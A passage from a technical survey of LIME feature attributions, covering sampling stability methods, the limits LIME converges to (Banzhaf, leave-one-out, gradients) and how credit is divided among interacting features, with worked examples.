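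Some instability is harmless and would persist however many masks were drawn. Words 2, 3 and 4 of the spam filter have identical limit coefficients, so which of them ranks first is random. S-LIME would keep drawing masks forever in such a case, so Zhou and colleagues set a maximum. The method addresses only sampling variance and does not change the effective weights. With text LIME's sampler and kernel, it would reliably rank the phrase words first and give word 1 a coefficient of about 1.8.

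### Putting intervals on the coefficients

A user could also accept the noise and estimate its size. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, fit the surrogate as a Bayesian regression, which returns a range of plausible values for each coefficient. They call the method BayesLIME, or BayesSHAP when it uses the Shapley kernel. In an example from COMPAS, a data set on criminal defendants, the ranges from 100 masks overlapped so much that no feature clearly ranked first, but with 2,000 masks "Female" did.

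The method also estimates how many masks a user needs. For the fair-coin sampler, an interval of $\pm h$ at 95% confidence takes about

$$n = \frac{4 s^2}{\bar\pi\,(h/1.96)^2}$$

masks, where $s^2$ is the weighted mean squared residual and $\bar\pi$ is the average weight. (Slack and colleagues call $h$ the width of the interval, but in their formula it is half the width.) For the spam filter with a flat kernel, $s^2 = 36$ and $\bar\pi = 1$. An interval of $\pm 0.5$ points therefore takes about 2,200 masks, exactly what the covariance formula gives.

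The two agree less well for narrow kernels. BayesLIME, like the CSI, assumes that residual variance is inversely proportional to a mask's weight. Its intervals are therefore too narrow where $n_{\text{eff}}$ is far below $n$ and the residuals don't grow with distance the way it assumes.

Slack and colleagues report explanations 53% more stable on average than those of LIME and SHAP. The centre of each interval is the coefficient that LIME or Kernel SHAP would return from the same masks, so any gain in stability must come from which masks the method draws and how many. They propose choosing masks where the surrogate is most uncertain, which makes the process up to twice as fast.

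A BayesLIME interval estimates the coefficient that LIME approaches as the number of masks grows. In the spam example, enough masks would give a narrow interval around 1.8 for word 1, far from the Shapley value of 7. BayesSHAP would centre the interval at 7 because it uses a different kernel. The Bayesian part of either method only measures the sampling noise.

### GLIME: sampling from the kernel

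A kernel that gives most masks a negligible weight wastes the model calls spent on them. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, avoid this by drawing masks in proportion to their effective weight and then weighting them all equally. In their version of image LIME, a mask with $s$ superpixels removed has weight $e^{-s/\sigma^2}$. Drawing from this kernel amounts to keeping each superpixel independently with probability

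$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2}} .$$

They call this GLIME-Binomial. It has the same effective weights as the LIME it replaces, so it converges to the same limit. In their experiments, the two sets of coefficients got closer as the number of masks grew.

They explained the predictions of two image classifiers on 100 ImageNet photographs, using ten random seeds. At $\sigma = 0.25$, LIME's lists of the top 20 superpixels from different seeds had a Jaccard index of about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 masks. GLIME-Binomial was stable with 200 to 400 masks. For an image with 20 superpixels, they calculate that a random mask has a probability of about 0.00002 of removing at most one superpixel. Unless a run draws such a mask, every random mask has a weight below $2 \times 10^{-14}$, and the penalty shrinks the coefficients toward zero. In their plots, LIME's $R^2$ at this width is close to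 zero.

This diagnosis is sound for a narrow kernel, but image LIME doesn't use one by default. Tan and colleagues describe 0.25 as the default width, but that default goes with cosine distance. They use Euclidean distance, as the original paper suggested, which makes the kernel far narrower at the same width. A mask that removes half of 20 superpixels then has a weight of about $10^{-70}$, compared with 0.5 under the public code's defaults. The index of 0.4 is also less informative than it seems, because two lists of 20 superpixels chosen at random from 40 would have an index of about a third.

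The stability of GLIME-Binomial depends heavily on $\sigma$. The last column below gives the index that Tan and colleagues report for 1,024 masks. The column before it gives the limit coefficient, $24p^2$, for a phrase word in the spam filter. The Shapley value of that word is 8.

| $\sigma$ | Chance that a superpixel stays | Phrase word's limit | GLIME-Binomial's Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
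| 0.25 | 0.9999999 | 24.0 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 23.1 | 0.772 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 12.8 | 0.725 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 6.2 | 0.661 |

The most stable setting, $\sigma = 0.25$, is also the furthest from the Shapley value. Its limit is leave-one-out, which needs only $d+1$ model calls and no sampling. The index of 0.998 at this setting is hard to interpret because, under the formula, a given superpixel is removed about once in nine million draws, so with 40 superpixels only about one run in 200 would remove anything. Either the code samples differently from the formula, or the runs give similar results because almost every mask leaves the image unaltered.

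At $\sigma = 5$ the weights are nearly equal, as in image LIME's default, so the index of 0.66 probably better reflects how noisy the default is. *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* (2022) also reports that LIME's explanations became less stable as $\sigma$ rose from 2 to 8, using a version of LIME in which a larger $\sigma$ widens the neighbourhood. SHAP had the best robustness scores.

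Tan and colleagues also prove sample-size bounds of order $d^5 2^{4d} e^{4/\sigma^2}$ for LIME and $d^5 e^{4/\sigma^2}$ for GLIME-Binomial, and conclude that GLIME-Binomial converges exponentially faster. (The main text states a larger bound for LIME than the one the appendix proves.) Both bounds give a sufficient number of masks, so comparing them can't establish that LIME needs more. The effective sample size is better evidence, because under their kernel LIME's falls by about half with every added superpixel, while GLIME-Binomial's stays at $n$.

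A second variant, GLIME-Gauss, adds Gaussian noise to the image instead of switching superpixels off. Its index was between 0.87 and 0.92 at every width and sample size in the comparison. GLIME-Gauss uses no reference image, so it changes the value function as well as the weights. When the features are single pixels and there is no penalty, its limit is the model's average gradient around the input, which measures sensitivity rather than dividing the prediction among the features.

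No value of $\sigma$ makes GLIME-Binomial return Shapley values in general. It matches them for a pairwise interaction only when $p = 0.5$, and for a three-way interaction like the spam filter's only when $p = 0.58$. But moving the kernel into the sampler works for any kernel, including Shapley's, and Captum's version of Kernel SHAP already does this.

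## 2020 to 2023: what LIME converges to with unlimited samples

As the number of masks grows, LIME's coefficients converge to fixed limits. Garreau and von Luxburg derived a formula for these limits in the table version of LIME, Mardaoui and Garreau for text, and Garreau and Mardaoui for images. All three papers leave out the ridge penalty and keep every feature in the fit. The published formulas do not look game-theoretic, but a little algebra turns the ones for images and tables into Banzhaf values.

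### Images and tables

Let $E_w$ be the average over all masks when each mask counts in proportion to its effective weight. In the limit, the normal equations make the surrogate's error uncorrelated with every $z_j$ under this average, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}_w(z_j, v) = \sum_k b_k\, \mathrm{Cov}_w(z_j, z_k).$$

Suppose the effective weights switch features independently and keep each one with probability $p$. Then every term on the right vanishes except $b_j\,p(1-p)$. The left side equals $p\,(E_w[v \mid z_j = 1] - E_w[v])$, and dividing gives

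$$b_j = \frac{E_w[v \mid z_j = 1] - E_w[v]}{1-p}.$$

The image sampler has $p = 1/2$. If the bandwidth is so large that all masks have nearly the same weight, the formula becomes

$$b_j = 2\,\bigl(E[v \mid z_j = 1] - E[v]\bigr),$$

which is Garreau and Mardaoui's result. The overall average lies halfway between the average with feature $j$ kept and the average with it removed. Doubling the difference therefore gives $E[v \mid z_j = 1] - E[v \mid z_j = 0]$, the Banzhaf value. For the spam filter $7z_1 + 24z_2z_3z_4$, the average output is 6.5 over all masks, 10 over masks with word 1 and 9.5 over masks with word 2, so the coefficients are 7 and 6.

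For tables with four bins per column, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula is

$$b_j = \frac{1}{c^d}\left\{ -\frac{4c}{4c-1}\, E[\pi f] + \frac{16c^2}{4c-1}\, E[\pi z_j f] \right\}, \qquad c = \tfrac14 + \tfrac34 e^{-1/(2\nu^2)},$$

where $E$ is the plain average over sampled rows and $\pi$ is a row's kernel weight. Each column multiplies the weight by 1 if its bin matches and by $e^{-1/(2\nu^2)}$ if it doesn't, so $c$ is the average factor per column and $c^d$ is the average weight of a row. Dividing by $c^d$ turns $E[\pi f]$ into $E_w[v]$. Under the effective weights a column matches with probability $p = 1/(4c)$, so $E[\pi z_j f]/c^d$ equals $p\,E_w[v \mid z_j = 1]$. After these substitutions the two fractions both become $1/(1-p)$, and the result is the general formula above.

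At any bandwidth, tabular LIME therefore converges to the weighted Banzhaf value that Marichal and Mathonet studied. With the default bandwidth, the keep-probability $p$ is 0.27 for ten columns and approaches 1/4 as columns are added. Such a low $p$ gives interactions little weight. LIME assigns each feature in the spam filter's phrase $24p^2$, about 1.7 with ten columns, while the feature's Shapley value is 8.

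### Text

The text sampler makes words disappear together, so the covariances between words don't vanish. Subtracting one word's normal equation from another's still gives a usable formula. Let $\alpha_1$ be the probability, under the effective weights, that a given word stays, and $\alpha_2$ the probability that two given words both stay. Then

$$b_i - b_j = \frac{E_w[z_i v] - E_w[z_j v]}{\alpha_1 - \alpha_2}.$$

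In a long text with a flat kernel, $\alpha_1$ is close to 1/2 and $\alpha_2$ to 1/3, so the difference is about $3\,(E[v \mid z_i = 1] - E[v \mid z_j = 1])$. Averaging over all words $j$ gives Mardaoui and Garreau's approximation,

$$b_i \approx 3\left(E[v \mid z_i = 1] - \frac1d \sum_k E[v \mid z_k = 1]\right).$$

A word gets a high coefficient if the output is higher when that word is present than when a typical word is.

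When the spam filter's four words appear in a long message whose other words have no effect, the average score is 16.60 if word 1 is present, 16.67 if a given phrase word is present, and 14.27 if a given irrelevant word is present. The coefficients are therefore about 7 for word 1 and 7.2 for each phrase word. A phrase word's coefficient lies between its Banzhaf value of 6 and its Shapley value of 8, as expected, because the flat text fit's size shares are more even than those of equal weights and less even than Shapley's.

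Text LIME lies between Banzhaf and Shapley only when the kernel is nearly flat, and the default kernel isn't. It gives more weight to samples that keep more words, where the rest of the phrase is more likely to be present, and this raises the attribution of each word in the phrase to about 10.4.

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME for tabular data gives zero to a feature the model ignores. Mardaoui and Garreau could not prove the same for text, where a word the model ignores can get a nonzero coefficient. In the four-word message, a phrase that doesn't include word 1 lowers word 1's coefficient by 5.2 points. The reduction is about half a point with ten words and approaches zero in long texts.

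LIME can diverge from exact attributions even when the text classifier is linear. Many classifiers use TF-IDF scores, which are higher for words that are frequent in the text and rare elsewhere, and which are often rescaled so that the vector of scores has length 1. When LIME deletes words, this rescaling raises the scores of the remaining words, so a model that is linear in the scores still has interactions between words. Mardaoui and Garreau found that, for such a model, LIME's coefficient for a word is about 1.36 times the product of the word's weight in the model and its score. This agreed well with their experiments, which consisted of 100 runs on a Yelp review with 29 distinct words.

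The agreement is partly luck. If all words have similar scores and a fraction $x$ of them stays, the rescaling multiplies each remaining score by $1/\sqrt{x}$, and LIME averages this factor over its size shares. Their derivation assumes a flat kernel, for which the average is 1.6. They got 1.36 because they applied the square root to an average instead of averaging the square roots, which they note underestimates the result. Their experiments used the default kernel, which lowers the true factor to 1.31, so the error from assuming a flat kernel nearly cancels the error from the square root. Shapley values average the same factor evenly over sizes, which gives about 1.75 for 29 words, apart from a small correction for the effect of each word on the others. Both methods would mostly rank the words the same, but LIME's numbers would be a quarter smaller.

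### Are the default settings close to Banzhaf values?

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) studies how much attributions change when the input or the model changes slightly. To analyze LIME alongside leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf values, the paper writes each method as a fixed matrix, with one row per feature, multiplied by the model's $2^d$ outputs, one for each subset of the $d$ features. LIME's matrix depends only on its sample weights, so Lin, Covert and Lee could compute it numerically and compare it with the others.

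LIME's matrix approached the Banzhaf matrix as the bandwidth grew and the leave-one-out matrix as it shrank. With 10, 15, 20 and 25 features, the difference between LIME's matrix and the Banzhaf matrix was near zero at the settings assumed to be LIME's defaults for images, text and tables.

Those settings differ from what the public code does:

| | Lin and colleagues | Public code |
|---|---|---|
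| Masks drawn | all equally often | equally often only for images |
| Distance | cosine | cosine for images and text, Euclidean for tables |
| $\sigma^2$ for images | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| $\sigma^2$ for text | 25 | 0.125 |
| $\sigma^2$ for tables | $0.75\sqrt{d}$ | $1.125\,d$ |

Here the kernel is $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$. The text value, $\sigma^2 = 25$, is off by a factor of 200, mainly because it omits the code's rescaling of cosine distances. On unscaled distances, it would give every mask a weight above 0.96, and the result would effectively be a Banzhaf fit.

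Lin and colleagues also use a lenient measure of difference, the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The Banzhaf matrix itself has a norm of $\sqrt{d\,2^{2-d}}$, which is 0.20 for ten features and 0.002 for 25, so a difference near zero could still be large in proportion. With six irrelevant features added to the spam filter and Lin and colleagues' image setting, LIME gives each phrase feature 7.0, compared with a Banzhaf value of 6.

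With the code's real samplers and widths, the limit coefficients for the spam filter depend on how many irrelevant features surround it:

| Features in all | Images: feature 1 | Images: each phrase feature | Text: feature 1 | Text: each phrase feature | Tables: feature 1 | Tables: each phrase feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.5 | 10.9 | 1.8 | 7.2 | 7 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 7 | 1.7 |
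| 100 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 10.5 | 7 | 1.5 |

The Banzhaf values are 7 and 6 in every row, and the Shapley values are 7 and 8.

Lin and colleagues' conclusion holds for images with many superpixels. The reason is the sampler more than the kernel. With 100 superpixels nearly every mask keeps about half of them, and over that narrow range the kernel changes little, so the fit behaves like a weighted Banzhaf fit with $p \approx 1/2 + 0.8/d$. With ten superpixels a phrase feature gets 30% more than its Banzhaf value. (It happens to be close to its Shapley value there, but only because the coefficient passes 8 on its way down from 10.9 to 6.2.)

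The conclusion doesn't hold for text of any length, because the text sampler draws every subset size equally often and the kernel therefore always has a wide range of sizes to weight. For tables, the limit is a Banzhaf value with the wrong probability $p$ of including each feature. Even a perfectly flat kernel leaves $p$ at 1/4 instead of the standard 1/2.

### Very narrow kernels

Lin and colleagues checked the leave-one-out limit numerically but did not prove it, though a short argument does. The leave-one-out surrogate matches the model on the full mask and on every mask with one feature removed. Its weighted error comes only from masks missing two or more features, so it is at most a constant times $w_{d-2}$, the kernel's weight for two removals. LIME's surrogate minimises the weighted error, so the same bound applies to it. On a mask with one removal, its squared error is therefore at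 most that constant times $w_{d-2}/w_{d-1}$. This ratio goes to zero as the kernel narrows, so in the limit LIME's surrogate matches the model on the same $d+1$ masks. Those $d+1$ values determine its coefficients, which must be the leave-one-out coefficients.

The argument holds only if the sampler keeps drawing the full mask. The image and table samplers do, but the text sampler always deletes at least one word, and the unaltered text appears only once, as the first row. As the number of masks grows, that row loses its influence. With a narrow kernel, the differences between coefficients then approach the leave-one-out differences, but the coefficients' common level depends on the masks that lack two words. For the four-word spam message, the coefficients approach −5, 12, 12 and 12, each 12 below the leave-one-out values of 7, 24, 24 and 24.

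For tables, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula again gives leave-one-out as the bandwidth $\nu$ goes to zero, which contradicts their statement that all the coefficients go to zero. The factor $4c - 1$ in the denominators vanishes, but so does the difference between the terms in the numerators, and the ratio tends to the average output with all bins matching minus the average with column $j$ in another bin. Their plot does show coefficients of zero at the left edge, but they made it with 1,000 rows and a ridge penalty of 1. At such small bandwidths the weights add up to almost zero, so the penalty dominates.

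### Coefficients that change sign or vanish

Between the two extremes a coefficient can cross zero. Take a word that adds 5 points to a score but costs 8 points whenever a second word is there too:

$$v = 5z_1 - 8z_1z_2.$$

If the effective weights keep each feature with probability $p$, the coefficient of word 1 is $5 - 8p$. A wide kernel with $p = 1/2$ gives +1, which is also the Shapley value. Leave-one-out gives −3, since deleting the word from the full text raises the score by 3. The sign changes at $p = 5/8$, which tabular LIME reaches at a kernel width of about 0.56.

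Changing the kernel width can also flip the sign of a LIME coefficient for real models. Narrowing the kernel from its default of 0.25 to about 0.1, to get a more local explanation, would have made the word "came" in Mardaoui and Garreau's text appear to count against the prediction instead of for it. Garreau and von Luxburg ran tabular LIME 100 times at each of many widths on a model of wine quality, and the coefficient of one of the four features they plotted changed sign as the width varied.

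They call this worrying and recommend a wide kernel, such as the default for tables. A wide kernel makes the coefficients insensitive to the exact width, but it doesn't bring them closer to Shapley values. On tables, a wide kernel means $p$ is near 1/4, so a feature in a pairwise interaction gets about a quarter of the interaction, whereas Shapley's rule gives it half.

Neither problem can arise in an additive model, where the bandwidth does not affect the limit. For a linear model on images, Garreau and Mardaoui show that a superpixel's coefficient is the same at every bandwidth. It is the sum, over the superpixel's pixels, of the model's weight for each pixel times the difference between that pixel's value and its replacement. This sum is also the superpixel's Shapley value under the same replacement rule.

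In tables, however, even a linear model can lose a coefficient, because of the bins. If column $j$ has slope $\lambda_j$, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula reduces to

$$b_j = \lambda_j \left(\mu_{\text{own}} - \mu_{\text{others}}\right),$$

where $\mu_{\text{own}}$ is the mean of the values LIME draws in the explained input's own bin, and $\mu_{\text{others}}$ is the average of the means in the other bins. Suppose the data are spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the input's value is 1. With four bins, its own bin runs from 0 to 5 and has a mean of 2.5, the other three means average −0.83, and the coefficient is 3.33 times the slope. With five bins, its own bin runs from −2 to 2. The mean there is 0, the other four also average 0, and the coefficient is zero whatever the slope. Garreau and von Luxburg ran this experiment with ten features and inputs near the middle of the range. Going from four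 bins to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero.

### The replacement rule as a second cause

Kernel SHAP would give this column $\lambda_j(1 - 0)$, one times the slope, with no bins involved. The difference from LIME's 3.33 comes from the value function, not the weights, since all weightings agree on an additive model. SHAP leaves a kept column at its original value and fills a removed one from a background row, while tabular LIME draws a new value from the same bin for a kept column and from a different bin for a removed one. Lin and colleagues analyse three common removal rules (a fixed reference, draws from the data, and draws that depend on the kept features), but not the one tabular LIME uses.

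With four bins, LIME's formula for a linear model is the same as

$$b_j = \tfrac43\,\lambda_j\,(\mu_{\text{own}} - \bar\mu),$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average over all four bins, roughly the mean of the data. SHAP has $\lambda_j(x_j - E[x_j])$. LIME uses the mean of the bin where SHAP uses the input's own value, and it scales the result up by a third because it never replaces a removed value with one from the same bin.

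In skewed data this can reverse the sign of an attribution. Suppose incomes in the four quartiles average 12, 24, 36 and 88 thousand, the overall mean is 40, and the top quartile begins at 38. For an applicant who earns 39 thousand, SHAP multiplies the slope by $39 - 40 = -1$. LIME multiplies it by the top quartile's average minus the average of the other three, $88 - 24 = 64$. If the loan model rewards income, SHAP gives this applicant's income a very small negative attribution and LIME gives it a large positive one.

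When features interact, the rule and the weights both affect the attributions, and a model with two features is small enough to separate their effects. Suppose a model predicts a room's floor area as length times width. In the data, length and width are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 8 metres. We explain the prediction for a room 6.5 metres long and 6.5 metres wide, which is 42.25 square metres.

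Under SHAP's rule, a removed side averages 4 metres. The outputs are $4 \times 4 = 16$ with neither side kept, $6.5 \times 4 = 26$ with one, and 42.25 with both. Adding the length raises the output by 10 if the width is absent and by 16.25 if it is present. Shapley's formula averages these two increases, which gives 13.1.

Under LIME's rule, a kept side is a draw between 6 and 8, with a mean of 7, and a removed side is a draw from the lower three bins, with a mean of 3. The outputs are 9, 21 and 49, so the length adds 12 without the width and 28 with it. With two columns and the default width, the width is present with an effective probability of 0.34, and LIME's coefficient is $12 + 0.34 \times 16 = 17.5$. Combining each rule with each set of weights gives:

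| | Shapley weights | Tabular LIME's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Removed sides come from the background data | 13.1 | 12.1 |
| Removed sides come from another bin | 20.0 | 17.5 |

In a case like this one, the replacement rule causes more of the disagreement between LIME and SHAP on a table than the kernel does. Changing the rule adds between 5 and 7 square metres to the attribution, while changing the kernel weights subtracts between 1 and 2.5.

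The rule also determines which inputs receive different LIME attributions. For a square room, SHAP attributes 10.6 to the length when the sides are 6.1 metres and 23.2 when they are 7.9 metres. LIME attributes 17.5 to the length in both cases, because both side lengths fall into the top bin.

### LIME without bins approaches a gradient

Some implementations skip the bins and fit the surrogate to the continuous values. Garreau and von Luxburg note that *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal et al., 2021) covers this case and finds that the explanations come close to those of gradient methods. These methods measure how fast the output changes as each input value changes.

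The reason is easiest to see with Gaussian noise. Add independent noise $\varepsilon_i$ with variance $s^2$ to each feature and fit a line to the outputs. With unlimited samples, the slope for feature $i$ is its covariance with the output divided by its variance, and for a smooth model integration by parts turns this into an average gradient:

$$b_i = \frac{E[\varepsilon_i\, f(x+\varepsilon)]}{s^2} = E\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x + \varepsilon)\right].$$

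Weighting the samples with a Gaussian kernel has the same effect as using narrower noise, because the product of two Gaussian curves is a narrower Gaussian curve. As the noise shrinks, the coefficient approaches the gradient at the input.

As the neighbourhood narrows, the design with masks approaches leave-one-out, the effect of removing a feature completely, while the design with continuous noise approaches the gradient, the effect of a tiny change. In the floor-area example with SHAP's rule, leave-one-out attributes $42.25 - 26 = 16.25$ square metres to the length. The gradient is 6.5 square metres per metre of extra length, which isn't a share of the prediction and has different units from the Shapley value of 13.1 square metres.

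The integrated gradients method averages the model's gradient along the straight line from a reference input to the input being explained, then multiplies the average by the change in each feature. The resulting attributions add up to the change in the model's output, as Shapley values do. If the model is linear along that line, summing the attributions over each superpixel gives the coefficients that image LIME converges to with unlimited samples.

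Garreau and Mardaoui tested how well this holds for neural networks, using 1,000 images from each of two data sets. They used the Jaccard index to compare the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients under LIME with the five under integrated gradients. On small 32-by-32-pixel images, the index was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with twelve layers. On full-sized photographs, it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2, 0.42 for DenseNet121 and 0.35 for InceptionV3, where random lists would score about 0.05. The coefficients were quite different even where the lists overlapped. Integrated gradients needed 20 gradient evaluations per image and LIME needed 1,000 model calls, but integrated gradients can replace LIME only for smooth models. A random forest has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so integrated gradients give every superpixel zero, while LIME's coefficients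 still reflect the jumps in the forest's output.

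## 2020 to 2026: how LIME divides credit among interacting features

If LIME and Shapley values use the same value function and LIME keeps every feature in the fit, their limits can differ only because of interactions. The simplest interaction is an all-or-nothing rule, whose output is 1 if $k$ particular features, called its members, are all present and 0 otherwise. A text classifier might respond this way to a four-word phrase, or an image classifier to a shape that spans four superpixels. Any value function is a constant plus a weighted sum of such rules, and each method's attributions for that function are the same weighted sum of its attributions for the individual rules. A method's attributions for single rules therefore determine its attributions for any model.

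### Credit for an all-or-nothing rule

The table shows a member's attribution minus that of an irrelevant feature. The LIME columns assume unlimited samples and a kernel so wide that every sampled mask has the same weight.

| Members $k$ | Shapley | Image LIME | Text LIME | Tabular LIME | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 1 |
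| 3 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.300 | 0.063 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.200 | 0.016 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.063 | 0.143 | 0.004 | 1 |
| Formula | $1/k$ | $1/2^{k-1}$ | $6/[(k+1)(k+2)]$ | $1/4^{k-1}$ | 1 |

All five columns follow from the size-share formula, which averages the change in output when a member replaces an irrelevant feature next to a random set of other features. The output rises from 0 to 1 only when that set contains the other $k-1$ members. If the set includes each feature with probability $x$, it contains all of those members with probability $x^{k-1}$. The methods differ only in how they weight $x$. Image LIME uses $x = 1/2$, tabular LIME $x = 1/4$ and leave-one-out $x = 1$, while Shapley values weight every $x$ from 0 to 1 equally, which gives $1/k$. Text LIME's shares, proportional to $t(d-t)$, correspond to a density of $6x(1-x)$, which gives $6\int_0^1 x^k(1-x)\,dx = 6/[(k+1)(k+2)]$.

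When LIME gives a member of a rule less credit than Shapley values do, no other feature receives the difference. The members of a five-way rule get a total of 1 from Shapley values, 0.31 from image LIME and 0.02 from tabular LIME. For a rule with $k$ members, image LIME's surrogate predicts $(k+1)/2^k$ for the full input. With five members that is 0.19, while the model outputs 1.

Sampling noise can also hide these small shares. If a fair coin flip decides whether each superpixel is shown, only about one random mask in a thousand shows all ten members of a ten-way rule. In a default run of 1,000 masks, the noise in a member's coefficient is about as large as its credit of 0.002, so the members are hard to tell from irrelevant superpixels.

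### Shape detectors, word products and boxes

Garreau and Mardaoui tested image LIME on a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape in a handwritten digit is brighter than 0.5, and 0 otherwise. They replaced removed superpixels with black. If the shape lay inside one superpixel, that superpixel got a coefficient of 1 and the rest got 0. If it spanned $k$ superpixels, each of them got about $1/2^{k-1}$, as in the table.

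They describe the importance as evenly divided. The shares are equal, but with three or more superpixels they no longer add up to 1. The division also depends on where the superpixel boundaries fall, since having even a tiny part of the shape in a second superpixel halves the first one's coefficient. Shapley values have the same weakness with two superpixels, because a superpixel is part of the rule however few of the shape's pixels it contains.

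For text, Mardaoui and Garreau derived the limit coefficients for an all-or-nothing rule, a product of $k$ word indicators. In a long text with a wide kernel, the coefficient of a word in the product exceeds that of any other word by $6(\alpha_k - \alpha_{k+1})$, where $\alpha_k \approx 1/(k+1)$ is the probability that $k$ given words all remain after the deletions. Substituting gives $6/[(k+1)(k+2)]$ again.

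Their experiment used a small decision tree on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words. The tree outputs 1 if "food" is present, or if "about" and "everything" both are:

$$v = z_1 + z_2z_3 - z_1z_2z_3 .$$

Over 100 runs with the default settings, LIME's coefficients matched the exact formula. We can also work out what each method gives the three words, measured from an irrelevant word:

| | "food" | "about" and "everything", each |
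|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Text LIME, wide kernel | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Text LIME, default kernel | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 |

Mardaoui and Garreau remark that words near the root of the tree receive more weight, and the same is true of Shapley values. Leave-one-out gives all three words zero weight, because the other two words are enough to keep the tree's prediction unchanged when "food" is deleted, and "food" is enough when either of the others is deleted.

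The corresponding result for tables concerns a model that outputs 1 inside a rectangular box and 0 outside it, which is the building block of a decision tree. If the box restricts $k$ columns and contains the explained input, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula gives each of those columns a coefficient of

$$p^{k-1}\, I,$$

where $p$ is the effective probability that a column matches. With the default kernel and ten columns, $p$ is 0.27, so a member of a three-way rule gets 0.07, slightly more than in the table. The factor $I$ is the probability that a draw from the input's own bins lands in the box. Suppose a loan model approves applicants only within a narrow range of age and a narrow range of income, and each range covers half of its bin. Then $I = 1/4$, and even an applicant inside the box gets coefficients only a quarter as large as the table's.

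Garreau and von Luxburg also found that a column can get positive credit when the explained input is far outside the box. Suppose the box fills one bin in each of two columns, and the input is in the right bin for column 1 but not for column 2. The model outputs 0 there and everywhere nearby. With a flat kernel, LIME gives column 1 a coefficient of 0.25 and column 2 one of −0.08. Garreau and von Luxburg call this an artifact and say it is less visible with many columns. Shapley values also give column 1 positive credit. With evenly spread background data, they are 0.09 for column 1 and −0.16 for column 2. These values have a clear interpretation because they divide up the difference between the model's output of 0 and its average output of 1/16. The input's value in column 1 made an output of 1 more likely, and its value in column 2 ruled it out.

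### Which feature comes first

The spam filter $7z_1 + 24z_2z_3z_4$ adds 7 points for word 1 and 24 points when the phrase words 2, 3 and 4 all appear. A method ranks the phrase words above word 1 if it gives each of them more than 7/24, or about 0.29, of the 24 points. In the row for $k = 3$, Shapley (0.333), text LIME (0.300) and leave-one-out (1) are above this threshold, while image LIME (0.250) and tabular LIME (0.063) are below it and rank word 1 first. Text LIME scores each phrase word only 0.2 points higher than word 1.

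The default kernels raise these shares by favouring fuller masks. For images, the formula from Garreau and Mardaoui's analysis gives a member

$$\frac{\sum_s \binom{d-k-1}{s-1}\,\psi_s}{\sum_s \binom{d-2}{s-1}\,\psi_s}, \qquad \psi_s = \exp\!\left(-8\Bigl(1 - \sqrt{1 - s/d}\Bigr)^2\right),$$

where $s$ is the number of removed superpixels and $\psi_s$ is the default kernel. For $k = 3$ this is 0.431 with four superpixels, 0.324 with ten and 0.289 with twenty, and it approaches 0.25 as the number grows. The ranking therefore depends on how finely LIME segments the image. With ten superpixels the three members outrank feature 1, and with twenty they fall just behind it, although the model hasn't changed and the added superpixels are irrelevant.

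The near-match with Shapley's 0.333 at ten superpixels doesn't extend to other rules under the same settings:

| Members $k$ | Shapley | Image LIME, 10 superpixels | Image LIME, very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.574 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.324 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.180 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.098 | 0.063 |

Compared with Shapley values, LIME gives too much credit for rules with two features and too little for rules with four or five. The error is close to zero for rules with three, so someone who compared the methods only on a three-feature rule in a ten-superpixel image would conclude that they agree.

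### Redundant features

Now suppose the filter adds 24 points if *any* of words 2, 3 and 4 is present, so that any one of them makes the other two redundant. Replacing an irrelevant word with one of them changes the output only if the other two are absent, so the credit is an average of $(1-x)^{k-1}$ instead of $x^{k-1}$.

| Points for each of words 2, 3 and 4 | All three needed | Any one suffices |
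|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 8 | 8 |
| Image LIME, wide kernel | 6 | 6 |
| Text LIME, wide kernel | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Tabular LIME, wide kernel | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 0 |

Word 1 gets 7 points throughout. The first three methods give $x$ and $1-x$ equal weight, so they can't distinguish a word that the filter requires from one that it could do without. Tabular LIME mostly samples rows in which few columns match. In those rows, a redundant column often changes the output by itself, while a required column rarely does because the other columns it needs rarely match too. Leave-one-out tests the opposite case, in which all the other features are present.

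LIME's default kernels for text and images move its attributions towards leave-one-out values. With ten superpixels, each member of the three-way rule gets a share of 0.324 if all three are needed and 0.176 if any one suffices. With ten words, the shares are 0.46 and 0.14. In an ordinary text explanation, a group of synonyms that each trigger the filter will therefore look much weaker than a phrase worth the same number of points, while Shapley values would be equal for the two.

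If a feature's coefficient rises when the surrogate is fitted to masks that keep more features, its effect depends on other features being present, whereas a fall towards zero means that other features can replace it. A user needs fits at more than one setting to see this.

### Interactions that cancel

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, point out that a feature can get a Shapley value of zero although it takes part in several interactions, if their signs differ. An extreme case is a sentiment model reading a review that calls a meal "not good, not bad". Suppose "good" adds 5 points, "bad" subtracts 5, and "not" reverses whichever of them is present:

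$$v = 5\,z_{\text{good}} - 5\,z_{\text{bad}} - 10\,z_{\text{not}}z_{\text{good}} + 10\,z_{\text{not}}z_{\text{bad}} .$$

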